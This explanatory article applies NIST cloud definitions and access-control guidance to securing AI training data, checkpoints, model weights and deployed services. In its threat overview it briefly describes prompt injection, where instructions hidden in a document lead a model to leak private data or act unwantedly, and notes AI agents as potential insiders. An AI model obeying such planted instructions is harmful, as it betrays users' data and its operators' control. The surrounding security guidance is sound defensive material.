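# NIST cloud security and access-control guidance applied to AI training, model weights and deployed services

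## What NIST guidance is and what an AI system has to protect

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance. The department's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes it as one of the country's oldest physical science laboratories. Its work includes computer security. In 2011 NIST published a definition of cloud computing, which roughly means renting shared computers over a network, and it has since issued guidance on who may do what in cloud systems.

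An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developers train and run most models in clouds, or in data centres built much like them, so NIST's cloud guidance is relevant to AI, although most of it was written with other software in mind. Guidance made for AI is new, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), by two NIST researchers, still found a lack of established standards and best practices for the security of AI data centres.

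### Whom the guidance binds

Congress gave NIST the task of developing security standards and guidelines for federal information systems, but NIST is not a regulator, and its guidance gets legal force through the Secretary of Commerce and federal law. The Secretary prescribes standards based on NIST's work and can make them compulsory under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires the head of each agency to comply. The text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, also covers systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf.

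NIST's compulsory standards are a short series called the Federal Information Processing Standards. Most of what NIST writes about clouds and AI is guidance, which agencies are expected to follow if the White House budget office tells them to or a compulsory standard refers to it. One such standard directs agencies to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security safeguards. Guidance can therefore be binding to different degrees, and agencies keep some latitude in how they apply it.

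NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials with authority over those systems expressly approve them. These systems hold classified information or serve intelligence work, military command or weapons. Congress left the rules for them to the President and the officials who already have authority over them. The interagency Committee on National Security Systems handles their cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A language model that drafts letters for a benefits office therefore comes under FISMA, but NIST's standards would not apply to a copy of the same model on a classified military network unless an official with authority over that network approved them.

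NIST's guidance is voluntary for private firms, because FISMA covers only federal systems and those run for federal agencies. Private companies build the most capable models, so the guidance is only advisory for most of the valuable model weights. A customer can still make following it a condition of sale, as the federal government does through FedRAMP, its programme for authorizing cloud services.

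### Finished documents and drafts

Much of NIST's AI material is unfinished, and the label on a document is the quickest guide to how much weight it can bear.

A final Special Publication (SP) has been through public comment and been approved by NIST's Editorial Review Board. An initial public draft is a complete text that NIST has opened to comment and may still change. Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, SP 800-239, is an initial public draft. NIST took comments on it from July 27 to September 25, 2026, and the text still has a placeholder for the date of the board's approval. The analysis aims only to compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, list the threats and lay the groundwork for later guidelines, so even the final version would not be a checklist that an auditor could apply.

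An interagency report usually contains research findings or supporting material. The main one on AI security, IR 8596, the *Cyber AI Profile*, adapts NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk to AI. The version in circulation is a "preliminary draft", a stage before the initial public draft. According to its note to reviewers, it is meant to share the direction of the technical content. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and that autumn the project page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

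A concept paper comes even earlier, because it proposes a document that nobody has written yet. In August 2025, NIST issued one for "overlays", versions of the SP 800-53 catalogue fitted to five uses of AI. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline for one of the five and asked for comments by February 13 to consider for an initial public draft. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no such draft when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026. By early 2026 there was also a concept paper on the identity and permissions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) invited comments on that paper until April 2.

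### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The titles of these projects changed in autumn 2026. On September 29, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in federal usage. The order covers executive-branch correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not alter regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents they had already issued. The full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

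The White House's stated reason for the new name is that it conveys what the technology can now do, according to a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving public attitudes to AI, which had been souring over electricity prices and jobs.

The order did not substantively change which systems federal guidance covers. It defines "Super Intelligence" as artificial intelligence under the existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, including a spam filter. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" means only an intellect beyond the best human minds, so a NIST title with "Super Intelligence" in it can badly mislead a newcomer about the contents. The definition may change, because the order gave the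 president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new one for Congress to enact.

NIST renamed its projects but not its documents. On October 20, it renamed the overlay project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS). The Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile, although the draft on its page is still titled *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST's AI centre, which worked on SP 800-239 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone searching for this material needs both sets of names. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies also mix the terms. California's governor has ordered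 state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

### One model, from raw data to public service

US law gives information security three aims. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can see the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that people entitled to use it can do so when they need to. The corresponding failures are theft, alteration and interruption. For an AI system, the form these failures take depends on the stage the model has reached.

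An imaginary company builds a model to answer questions about medicines, using published papers and licensed patient records. It keeps the raw data, some of it copied from outside, in a large storage system. A thief who gets in takes private records and a collection that may have been expensive to assemble. Alteration is harder to notice than theft. If someone "poisons" the data by adding false dosage tables to the papers, the damage may not appear in the model's answers until months later. Guo and Tomlinson therefore emphasize provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has handled it. Interruption matters most when a model learns from a continuous stream, because an attacker can keep fresh data from arriving in time.

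The next stage is training, in which software splits the text into small units called tokens and thousands of accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic) adjust the weights step by step until the model predicts the data well. During the run, the chips' memory holds training data, the current weights and the corrections to them. If the operator does not clear that memory after a job, the next customer on the same chip may be able to read what remains. Integrity can fail even without an attacker, because a defective chip sometimes returns a wrong result and raises no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Hardware failures also threaten availability. Guo and Tomlinson say they happen daily and sometimes hourly at this scale, and a single failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks.

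The company guards against such losses by saving checkpoints, intermediate copies of the model from which training can resume. Checkpoints improve availability but put confidentiality at risk, because each one contains the model's full weights at that moment, and one from late in the run may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. There can be many of them, in storage that many jobs and people can reach. Checkpoints are also a good target for tampering, because if training restarts from an altered copy, everything learned afterwards builds on the alteration.

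When training ends, the final weights are a set of files. Anyone who copies them gets the trained model without paying for the data or the chips. Changing them, whether by attack or by mistake, changes how the model behaves for every user. Guo and Tomlinson warn that staff may accidentally put an incorrect or unapproved model into service. If no good copy of the files survives, the company has to train the model again. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They no longer need to keep the weights secret, but they still need to protect their integrity, because an attacker can offer a doctored copy under a familiar name.

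Finally, the company opens the model to the public. A gateway checks each request and passes it to machines that run the model, a step called inference. The company must now also protect customers' questions, which may reveal their illnesses, and the logs it keeps to detect attacks, which contain those same questions. A rival can send the model huge numbers of queries and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson class this "distillation" as intellectual property theft, even though the rival never obtains the weights. Another attacker may hide instructions in a document that the model will read, so that it discloses private information or takes an unwanted action (prompt injection). Requests designed to need an unusual amount of computation can slow the service or shut it down for everyone else.

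Guo and Tomlinson list what could go wrong but don't estimate how often each thing happens in AI data centres. Their list is useful for seeing where the assets are, but much less useful for deciding which to protect first.

### Subjects, operations and objects

Most of these failures involve a person or program doing something they should not have been able to do. Access control means using rules to try to prevent this, and it has a small vocabulary.

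A subject is anyone or anything that makes a request, such as a person, a running program or a device. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among a data centre's potential insiders, along with employees and contractors, so an agent is a subject too. An object is the resource the subject wants to use, such as a file of weights, and an operation is what the subject wants to do to it, such as read or delete it. Authentication establishes that a subject is who or what it claims to be, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines whether that subject may perform that operation on that object. Either can fail without the other failing. For example, a thief with an engineer's password passes authentication as the engineer and can then do whatever the engineer is authorized to do.

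In symbols, a request is a triple (*s*, *op*, *o*), and a policy is a set *P* of permitted triples. The system grants the request only if (*s*, *op*, *o*) belongs to *P*. For the medicines company, a small policy might look like this:

| Subject | Training data | Checkpoints | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | read, write | – | – |
| Training program | read | read, write | – |
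| Release reviewer | – | read, publish | – |
| Serving program | – | – | read |

"Publish" here means copying a checkpoint, unchanged, into the folder of released weights.

Least privilege is the principle that each subject gets only the access its task requires. The training program needs to read the patient records but not edit them, so it gets read-only access, and a fault in it cannot damage the originals. The serving program gets no access to the records. An attacker who takes it over therefore cannot open the files, but might still recover some of their contents, because a model may have memorized parts of its training data.

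Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, an engineer who prepares the data needs a reviewer to release the model, and the reviewer cannot alter it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this kind of arrangement, with human approval before a model goes into production. An engineer who poisons the data still succeeds if the reviewer's tests miss the effect.

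Two entries in this example remain awkward however carefully the company writes its policy. The serving program must be able to read the released weights to run the model, so whoever controls that program can try to copy them out. The public also needs permission to send questions. A patient asking about a dose and a rival collecting answers to build an imitation model perform the same operation on the same object, so a rule about triples cannot allow one and block the other.

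## The NIST definition of cloud computing, tested on AI services

The medicines company could buy its own machines, rent them, or pay another firm to run a model for it. The choice affects who could read the weights and the patients' questions. NIST's terms for describing such choices come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (SP 800-145; Mell and Grance, 2011). NIST announced the final version in October 2011, after 15 drafts.

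### What the definition contains

Mell and Grance define cloud computing as a way of giving people network access, whenever they want it, to a shared pool of computing resources. They must be able to obtain and release those resources quickly, with little effort and little contact with the provider. The provider is the party that runs the service, and the consumer is the party that uses it. Every cloud has five "essential characteristics":

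- On-demand self-service: the consumer can obtain server time or storage automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff.
- Broad network access: the service works over a network through standard mechanisms, from phones, laptops and other kinds of device.
- Resource pooling: several consumers, or tenants, share the provider's resources, which the provider reassigns as demand changes. Consumers generally don't know exactly where their resources are, though they may be able to choose a country, state or data centre.
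- Rapid elasticity: the consumer can add and release capacity quickly as demand changes, so the supply often looks unlimited.
- Measured service: the system meters use, for example by storage, processing or active accounts, and both parties can see the figures.

The three service models differ in what the consumer gets. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the consumer gets processing, storage and networks on which it can run almost any software. In platform as a service (PaaS), it can run its own or acquired applications on the provider's infrastructure, using programming languages and tools that the provider supports. In software as a service (SaaS), it uses an application that the provider runs, such as web-based email.

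Control moves to the provider along the same sequence. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2011), in *NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture*, divide the software into layers, and their account gives this split:

| Layer | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | consumer | consumer | provider |
| Middleware, such as libraries and databases | consumer | provider | provider |
| Operating system | consumer | provider | provider |
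| Physical machines | provider | provider | provider |

A SaaS consumer may still control a few settings of its own, and a PaaS consumer may control some settings of the environment in which its application runs. An IaaS consumer also controls its storage and sometimes a few network components, such as a firewall on its own machine. It controls the operating system inside its virtual machine, but not the host system underneath, which the provider runs.

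The four deployment models describe who may use the infrastructure. A private cloud serves one organization, a community cloud serves a group of organizations with shared concerns, and a public cloud is open to anyone. A hybrid cloud joins two or more separate clouds so that data and applications can move between them. A private cloud can be off the organization's premises, and another company can own and run it. A developer that trains models in a private cloud and sends overflow requests to a public one has a hybrid cloud if data and applications can move between the two.

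Mell and Grance intended the definition in SP 800-145 for broad comparisons and as a starting point for discussion. They call the service and deployment models a "simple taxonomy" and say they don't intend to prescribe how anyone deploys a system or runs a business. A service that doesn't match the definition therefore breaks no rule. Mell said in NIST's announcement that the definition helps buyers determine "the extent to which" a product has the characteristics of a cloud, which suggests that matching is a matter of degree.

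### Seven AI services

Buyers often need to know whether a product counts as cloud computing, and some vendors reportedly used the word "cloud" for products without the five characteristics. NIST responded with a set of tests in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018). Simmon interprets "essential" to mean that the provider must be able to offer a characteristic, whether or not a given customer uses it. He gives a strict test and a looser one for each of self-service, network access and elasticity. The looser tests depend on the customer's requirements, so two customers can reach different answers about the same product, and Simmon warns that their results are not comparable.

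Neither document discusses AI models. The table applies Simmon's tests to typical versions of seven services. Its entries for weights, data and logs are inferred from who runs each layer, and a contract can change them. "Holds" refers to control of the stored copy rather than physical possession, because a consumer's files on rented machines are still physically in the provider's possession.

| Service | Characteristics | Model | Who holds the weights | Who holds the data | Who holds the logs |
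|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator rented by the hour | All five | IaaS, public | Consumer | Consumer | Consumer for its software, provider for machines and billing |
| Dedicated cluster reserved for a year | Network access and metering; the rest depend on the contract | IaaS, private, if it is a cloud | Consumer | Consumer | Consumer for its software, provider for machines |
| Managed fine-tuning | All five | PaaS, loosely | Provider, often including the tuned copy | Consumer has the originals, provider a working copy | Provider, with progress reports to the consumer |
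| Model reached through an API | All five | SaaS, arguably PaaS | Provider | Provider receives every request; consumer can keep its own record | Provider for the service, consumer for its own application |
| Consumer chatbot | All five | SaaS, public | Provider | Provider, though users can usually see their own chats | Provider |
| Developer's own data centre, own training only | Depends on sharing inside the company | None, or IaaS on a private cloud | Developer | Developer | Developer |
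| Open weights on machines rented by the hour | All five | IaaS, public | Consumer has its own copy of public files | Consumer | Consumer for its software, provider for machines and billing |

An accelerator rented by the hour fits the definition most easily, although it may not meet the elasticity requirement if the provider regularly runs out of chips. Running open weights on it doesn't change the classification. The organization that published the weights provides no service, sees no requests and can't recall the files. If another company runs the same weights and sells access to them, its customers are using a model API, and that company receives their data.

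In managed fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples and the provider's software adjusts an existing model to fit them. PaaS is the closest service model because the customer now has something of its own on the provider's infrastructure. The match is loose because adjusted weights aren't an application in the sense of NIST's 2011 definition. Control of the tuned copy also matters commercially, since a customer that can't download it can't take it to another provider.

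A data centre that a developer uses only for its own training may be a private cloud, depending on how its machines are allocated. Mell and Grance describe a private cloud as serving one organization with multiple consumers inside it, such as business units. The site can qualify if several research teams request machines through an automated system, with the infrastructure group as their provider. The group need not charge them, because Simmon accepts metering that only shows managers what each team used. The site does not qualify if engineers assign all of it by hand to one training run.

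AI data centres lack standards of their own, and calling the site a private cloud doesn't supply them. Without such standards, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says, leading developers and data centre operators must either treat AI infrastructure like a traditional data centre or improvise safeguards.

### Is a reserved cluster a cloud?

According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the companies building the most advanced models have partnered with cloud providers to get access to the latest computing hardware. Suppose one of these AI companies signs a one-year contract for exclusive use of 4,000 accelerators.

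Negotiating with a sales team is not self-service. But once the contract starts, the developer's engineers may be able to start and stop machines without involving the provider's staff. Simmon interprets self-service broadly, allowing approvals inside the customer's own organization and even a ticketing system, if the machines arrive as fast as the service agreement requires. The developer can therefore have self-service within its 4,000 accelerators, but not for additional ones.

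Elasticity is harder to find here. Simmon's strict test requires allocation to change automatically and almost in real time, for example within five minutes. The developer can move machines between jobs that quickly, but it can't get more than its 4,000. If it switches off a thousand, it probably still pays for them, so it loses the benefit Simmon associates with elasticity, that costs fall with use.

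The looser test is whether capacity changes fast enough to meet the customer's requirements. A developer that plans to keep every chip busy all year needs no changes in capacity, so a fixed block of machines could pass with no elasticity. The strict test seems better here because the looser one does not distinguish a cloud from ordinary equipment rental.

The arrangement can still qualify as cloud computing because of the provider's other products, since the provider only has to offer each characteristic. If the 4,000 accelerators are part of a larger service, and the developer can add machines by the hour when it wants them, then all five characteristics hold and the reservation is only a way of paying. Pooling holds because Simmon counts a service that could serve several tenants, however many it has. If the provider built the cluster for this one customer and any expansion needs a new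 contract, the arrangement is closer to renting a data centre. The developer might then run a private cloud on the cluster for its own research teams, so the machines would be a cloud for those teams even though they would not be one for the developer.

### Is a model API a platform or an application?

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. For example, a hospital's scheduling program might send patients' messages to a model and get back suggested appointments, without the hospital managing the machines that run the model.

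Simmon distinguishes the service models by the capability the customer gets and by the main type of customer, which is end users for SaaS, developers for PaaS and IT operations staff for IaaS. These criteria conflict for a model API. Most customers are developers who build products on the model, which points to PaaS. But the capability in PaaS is to deploy an application onto the provider's infrastructure, and the hospital's program can run on the hospital's own servers. The hospital is using someone else's finished program, as in SaaS. Mell and Grance's definition of SaaS expressly includes applications used through a program interface, and Simmon adds that an application doesn't become a platform just because customers can extend it.

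A plain API fits SaaS better than PaaS, because who controls what depends on the capability provided, not on the customer's profession. The hospital may be able to choose a model, write standing instructions for it and adjust how much its answers vary, but those are settings. If the provider also hosts the hospital's own code, that part of the service is PaaS. A company can sell both through one account, so each service needs its own label.

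Someone who gives more weight to the main customers could reasonably classify even the plain API as PaaS. The practical difference is small because, under either label, the provider protects the weights, the machines and its stored copies of the requests, while the hospital protects its account, its own program and the patient data before sending it.

### Duties and rules

Liu and colleagues treat security as a shared responsibility and propose examining each safeguard to see which party is better placed to carry it out. Their example is account management in IaaS, where the provider typically sets up the first privileged accounts on the system and the consumer manages user accounts for the application it has installed there.

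If the medicines company rents accelerators, it has to update the operating system, decide which staff can read the checkpoints and keep records of who did. If it buys access to a model through an API, the provider does the equivalent work, but the company still has to guard the secret key that identifies it to the provider, decide which patient details to send and check what its program does with the answers. A buyer who thinks "software as a service" means the provider handles everything will neglect these duties. The service models give little detail on who may do what inside each layer. NIST covers this in SP 800-210, its guidance on cloud access control.

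Whether a company counts as a cloud provider can also decide whether a rule applies to it. A 2025 executive order retained an earlier directive for NIST to write guidelines on how cloud service providers manage cryptographic keys and access tokens, the digital credentials that let a program use a service. NIST addressed the resulting draft, IR 8587, to federal agencies and cloud service providers, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. A company selling a model API would be a cloud provider under the 2011 definition. A developer that trains only for itself would at most be a provider to its own staff, and guidelines of this sort are probably not meant for such a company. Vendors face a similar question under FedRAMP, where they have to know whether they sell a cloud service.

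SP 800-145 alone can't settle these questions, because a law or contract may define "cloud" differently. A system that doesn't meet the definition can also still be regulated. FISMA, for example, covers a federal agency's systems whether or not they are clouds.

### Brokers, carriers and auditors

A provider and a consumer are often not the only parties involved. Liu and colleagues add three others.

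A cloud broker stands between consumers and providers. In Liu and colleagues' terms, it may improve a single service, for example by managing identities or reporting on performance (intermediation), combine several services into a new one (aggregation), or combine services without fixing which providers it uses (arbitrage). A company that sends each prompt to whichever developer's model is cheapest at that moment fits the description of arbitrage. This matters for confidentiality because the broker can see the prompts unless someone has encrypted them against it, and the consumer may not know which providers receive them, as in one of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, where the actual providers are invisible to the consumer.

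A cloud carrier moves data between provider and consumer. It is usually a telecommunications company, but Liu and colleagues include firms that physically transport high-capacity hard drives. A developer that ships its training data to a rented cluster on drives therefore relies on a carrier, and losing those drives in transit is a confidentiality failure. The provider makes the agreement with the carrier and may require dedicated, encrypted connections.

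A cloud auditor independently examines a service's security, privacy or performance. An AI developer can't observe some of the facts that matter most to it. Under Simmon's tests, the provider has to confirm whether tenants share resources and whether a private cloud is exclusive, so a developer that has paid for a dedicated cluster has to trust the provider unless an auditor can check. Liu and colleagues cite the 2011 federal cloud strategy, which advised agencies to include a right to third-party assessment in their contracts.

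One company can have several of these roles. The hospital's software supplier might be a consumer of the model API and a provider to the hospital. If the supplier uses several clouds, somebody has to coordinate them. The NIST draft *Multi-Cloud Architecture Challenges* (Iorga, Goren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer that takes computing from Amazon, AI from Google and identity services from Microsoft. That customer is responsible for the connections, security policies and data transfers between them. If a provider sells the combination as a finished package, the provider coordinates it. Iorga and colleagues warn that cloud companies divide responsibility with their customers in different ways, so a duty that one provider accepts may fall to the customer at another.

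### An old definition

Michael Daconta, a former metadata manager at the Department of Homeland Security, was an early critic of the definition. In Route Fifty's *Why NIST's cloud definition is fatally flawed* (2012), he argued that it was incomplete, distorted and short-sighted. He said it left out big data and chose three services from an almost unlimited number of "things as a service". He also thought it wrongly implied that SaaS is built on PaaS and PaaS on IaaS, and that all three matter equally. In his view, IaaS was just a way of dividing up servers, while the real novelty of the cloud was software that makes many machines work as one.

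The complaint about layers is weak because Liu and colleagues had already explained in 2011 that an application can run directly on cloud resources without a platform or rented virtual machines beneath it. The complaint about the number of services is not much stronger, because a taxonomy needs a few broad categories. Simmon collected more than 80 marketing terms, including "Light as a Service", and NIST declined to define any of them.

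Daconta's point about many machines working as one has held up better. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators in a single job, and its success depends on the network between them. Yet under the NIST definition, renting one accelerator for an afternoon and renting a share of a supercomputer for a month are both IaaS.

Newer services also fit awkwardly into NIST's three service models, which were never meant to describe every product. In serverless computing, which Amazon popularized in 2014, customers run code without managing servers, and the system scales and bills automatically. The literature often places it alongside PaaS, but according to the review *High-Performance Serverless Computing* (2026), it still has no universally accepted formal definition.

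The main argument for keeping the definition is that it is already widely used. A list of cloud publications from NIST (2016), last updated in May 2025, still shows the 2011 text as final. Iorga and colleagues took their service and deployment models from it in August 2026, and academic papers such as *Towards a Cloud Fog Edge System for Smart Building* (2026) still begin with it. Replacing it would mean revising or reinterpreting the guidance built on it. The definition also gives usable answers for most of the seven AI services, and the difficult cases depend on contract details that would still matter under a new definition.

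Its more serious weakness for AI is that it has no separate role for a model's owner. Suppose a cloud company sells a hospital access to a model that another firm developed. The cloud company is the provider and the hospital is the consumer. The developer owns the model weights, the most valuable files in the system, but may neither run the machines nor buy the service. Simmon notes that a SaaS provider may be a different party from the application's developer, but he gives the developer no role of its own. The contract between the developer and the cloud company therefore has to specify who may read or copy the weights, and the hospital may never see that contract.

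## Access control in cloud systems: who may do what to which resource

A contract can forbid a cloud company's staff to copy a developer's weights, but technical controls are needed to stop them. *General Access Control Guidance for Cloud Systems* (SP 800-210; Hu, Iorga and colleagues, 2020) is NIST's main advice on setting such controls in a cloud. It covers infrastructure, platform and software as a service (IaaS, PaaS and SaaS) in turn. It does not mention AI, so anyone who wants to use it to protect model weights has to work out how the advice applies to them.

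### Advice that builds up by layer

Hu and colleagues treat the service models as a hierarchy. Their advice on an IaaS component, such as the network or storage, also applies when that component sits beneath a platform or an application. PaaS and SaaS each add further concerns. A company that sells a model through an API therefore needs the advice for all three service models, even though its customers never see a virtual machine. If an application has no platform under it, the advice still applies to whichever components are present.

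Responsibility for access control still depends on who controls each layer, as in Liu and colleagues' scheme, and not on the hierarchy alone. In SaaS, the provider's administrators are responsible for everything except the consumer's application data.

Hu and colleagues start from five essential characteristics of a cloud, dropping self-service from the 2011 list and adding data sharing. Each characteristic makes access control harder. Attackers can flood a cloud with requests because it is open to the network, and data may leak between tenants because they share hardware. An elastic system has to check new machines quickly before giving them work. Metering creates records that consumers should be able to read but not change, since otherwise they could falsify their bills.

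On data sharing, Hu and colleagues hold that all data except logs always stays under the consumer's control. The provider may store it but should not have access to it. They acknowledge that administrators might be able to read unencrypted data, in which case the provider should flag it and tell the consumer immediately. This requirement suits a storage service better than an AI service. An ordinary model API has to process each prompt in readable form, so the provider would have to flag nearly every prompt.

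They also cover companies that sell a platform or application but store the data on another provider's infrastructure, as many AI companies do. Such a company should tell the consumer where the data will be stored and to what extent the infrastructure provider, foreign entities or authorities can access it. Hu and colleagues add that a public consultation and hearing must come before the decision. A private AI firm seems unlikely to hold a public hearing before moving customers' prompts to another data centre.

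### Infrastructure: networks, hypervisors and virtual machines

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. IaaS security depends heavily on the hypervisor.

Tenants share the network too, so Hu and colleagues call for boundaries between tenants and for allowlists, which block every connection not listed. One method tags traffic with a virtual network's number, and the equipment delivers only traffic with the right tag. On a training cluster, an allowlist could let the machines reach each other and their storage but not the open internet.

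Only authorized cloud administrators should have access to the hypervisor. Hu and colleagues describe an attack in which a customer rents a virtual machine and installs a malicious operating system on it. The attacker then takes over the hypervisor from inside the virtual machine and alters the memory of other customers' machines. In an AI cluster, that memory may hold model weights.

Virtual machines on the same computer need isolation from each other. Even without direct access, information can leak between them through a covert channel, in which one program picks up traces that another leaves in shared hardware. A shared clipboard can leak information more simply, and Hu and colleagues recommend that organizations have a policy on clipboard sharing. They also recommend quotas, so that one virtual machine cannot use up the computing power the others need.

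When a customer pauses a task, the cloud system may save the virtual machine's state and data as an image and later resume it elsewhere. Hu and colleagues recommend protecting these images against unauthorized reading and tampering, and monitoring access to sensitive data in inactive machines. This matters for AI because an image of a paused training machine can contain the current model weights, as a checkpoint does, but the company's rules for its checkpoint folder may not cover the image.

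Administrators manage all of this through the cloud's own APIs. Hu and colleagues suggest a service to monitor the APIs, because without monitoring the hypervisors and networks may enforce the wrong rules or none. They also favour management software that grants different levels of access. One person might only view a machine's settings, while another controls that machine and a third controls everything.

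### Platforms: data in shared memory

On a platform, several customers' applications may share one operating system, separated by software containers instead of virtual machines. Hu and colleagues focus here on data in memory while a program runs. An attacker on the same computer can sometimes learn another application's secrets through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The remedy is to clear the cache whenever the processor switches between applications. Doing that every time would slow the machine badly, so Hu and colleagues recommend it only for highly sensitive data.

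The platform's APIs should prevent each user's application from accessing other users' data. A modern application may consist of many small programs, called microservices, written in different programming languages. Hu and colleagues recommend managing the access rules for all of them centrally, perhaps with a separate authorization server that makes the access decisions.

### Applications: owners, copies and tenants

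In SaaS, the provider's database holds the consumer's data, so the data owner needs to know where the provider keeps it, for how long, and whether the provider can decide who sees it. Encryption helps if only authorized users get the keys, but it slows down a large service. Privileges change as people join, move and leave, and Hu and colleagues want a way to grant and revoke them flexibly or in real time.

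Providers often keep copies of data in several places, sometimes in several countries, so that the service keeps running after a failure. Every copy needs the same access rules, and any change to the rules has to apply to all of them. For example, a developer that serves a model from 12 regions has at least 12 copies of the weights. If it revokes an engineer's access in only one region, the engineer can still access the copies in the other 11.

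Tenants of one application may have their data stored side by side. A flaw in the application, or code injected by an attacker, can expose one tenant's data to another, so the design has to keep each tenant's data separate. The provider and its tenants also have to agree on which user attributes the access rules will use. The rules are inflexible if they use too few attributes and become complicated if they use too many.

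Hu and colleagues point out that a consumer who enters its access rules into the provider's system may have to give the provider sensitive information that the rules depend on. For example, a hospital that lets clinicians ask a model only about their own patients would have to tell the provider who is treating whom. Under federated authorization, the hospital manages the rules on its own side and the provider's application enforces the result.

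### Within one cloud and between several

A consumer's virtual machines may need to work together, whether they run on one computer or many. Hu and colleagues recommend opening access between them while they collaborate and closing it afterwards. A training run fits this pattern because its machines exchange data constantly for days or weeks and then no longer need to communicate.

Collaboration between different providers' clouds is harder. Two providers may use the same attribute name for different privileges, so an "operator" who can restart machines at one might be able to delete storage at the other. Some systems merge the providers' rules into one global policy. Hu and colleagues offer no full solution, but they consider a global policy inefficient because the connections are temporary and each provider's rules keep changing.

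### Rules in three parts

For each service model, Hu and colleagues list possible rules made up of a subject, an operation and an object, with conditions such as time, location and security impact level. They leave the system's designer to decide whether to permit or refuse each one. The decisions below are examples for AI services and do not come from NIST.

| Service model | Possible rule | One answer for an AI service |
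|---|---|---|
| IaaS | A virtual machine writes to the hypervisor | Refuse |
| IaaS | A virtual machine reads from or writes to another on the same computer | Allow within one customer's training job, while it runs |
| PaaS | An application's user reads data in memory | Allow for that application's data only |
| PaaS | The provider copies an application's data | Allow if the same access rules cover the copy |
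| SaaS | A user runs the application | Allow for registered customers within their quotas |
| SaaS | One hosted application's virtual machine runs another application's code | Refuse unless the two are meant to work together |

The NIST guidance reserves the hypervisor for cloud administrators, but one of its examples proposes that an authorized IaaS customer who needs cloud services should be able to log in to it. In that example, "hypervisor" may mean the management software through which customers order machines. A designer who took the example literally would give every tenant access to the most sensitive layer.

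### Roles and attributes

Rules like these refer to kinds of subject, so a system needs a way to sort people and programs into kinds. In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles and gives each subject one or more roles. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of roles subject *s* holds, and let *perm*(*r*) be the set of operation-object pairs attached to role *r*. The system grants a request (*s*, *op*, *o*) when (*op*, *o*) belongs to *perm*(*r*) for at least one *r* in *R*(*s*).

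Roles work well when everyone with the same job needs the same access, but not when access must depend on more than the job. Suppose the medicines company has 25 projects, each with its own licensed data, and the licences forbid mixing data between projects. A single "data engineer" role would give every data engineer access to all 25 collections. The company can create separate roles for each project, but if it also distinguishes four jobs and three levels of sensitivity, it may need to maintain up to 4 × 25 × 3 = 300 roles. Even then, a fixed role cannot express a condition like "only while the training run is in progress".

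The alternative is attribute-based access control (ABAC), which *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines for federal agencies. The system checks attributes of the subject, the object and the operation, and sometimes environmental conditions, against a policy, then permits or denies the request. In the guide's example, nurse practitioners in a cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department gets access when she is assigned the matching attributes, without any change to the rule. A role can be one of the attributes, so an ABAC system can still use roles where they work.

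The guide explains how to introduce ABAC but does not compare its cost and effectiveness with those of the alternatives, so it does not show that a team of five should adopt it. ABAC also depends on correct attributes. An engineer who can relabel a file from "restricted" to "public" can gain access to it without changing any rule. NIST covers the preparation, accuracy and security of attributes in a separate publication, SP 800-205, according to MeriTalk.

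### Zero trust

An access rule only affects requests that are checked against it. Organizations have traditionally put a firewall around their network and given logged-in users broad access to the resources inside, so an intruder who gets past the firewall can move between machines with few barriers. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes NIST's alternative. Its premise is that an attacker may already be inside the network, so a request is not trusted just because it comes from the internal network or from a device the organization owns.

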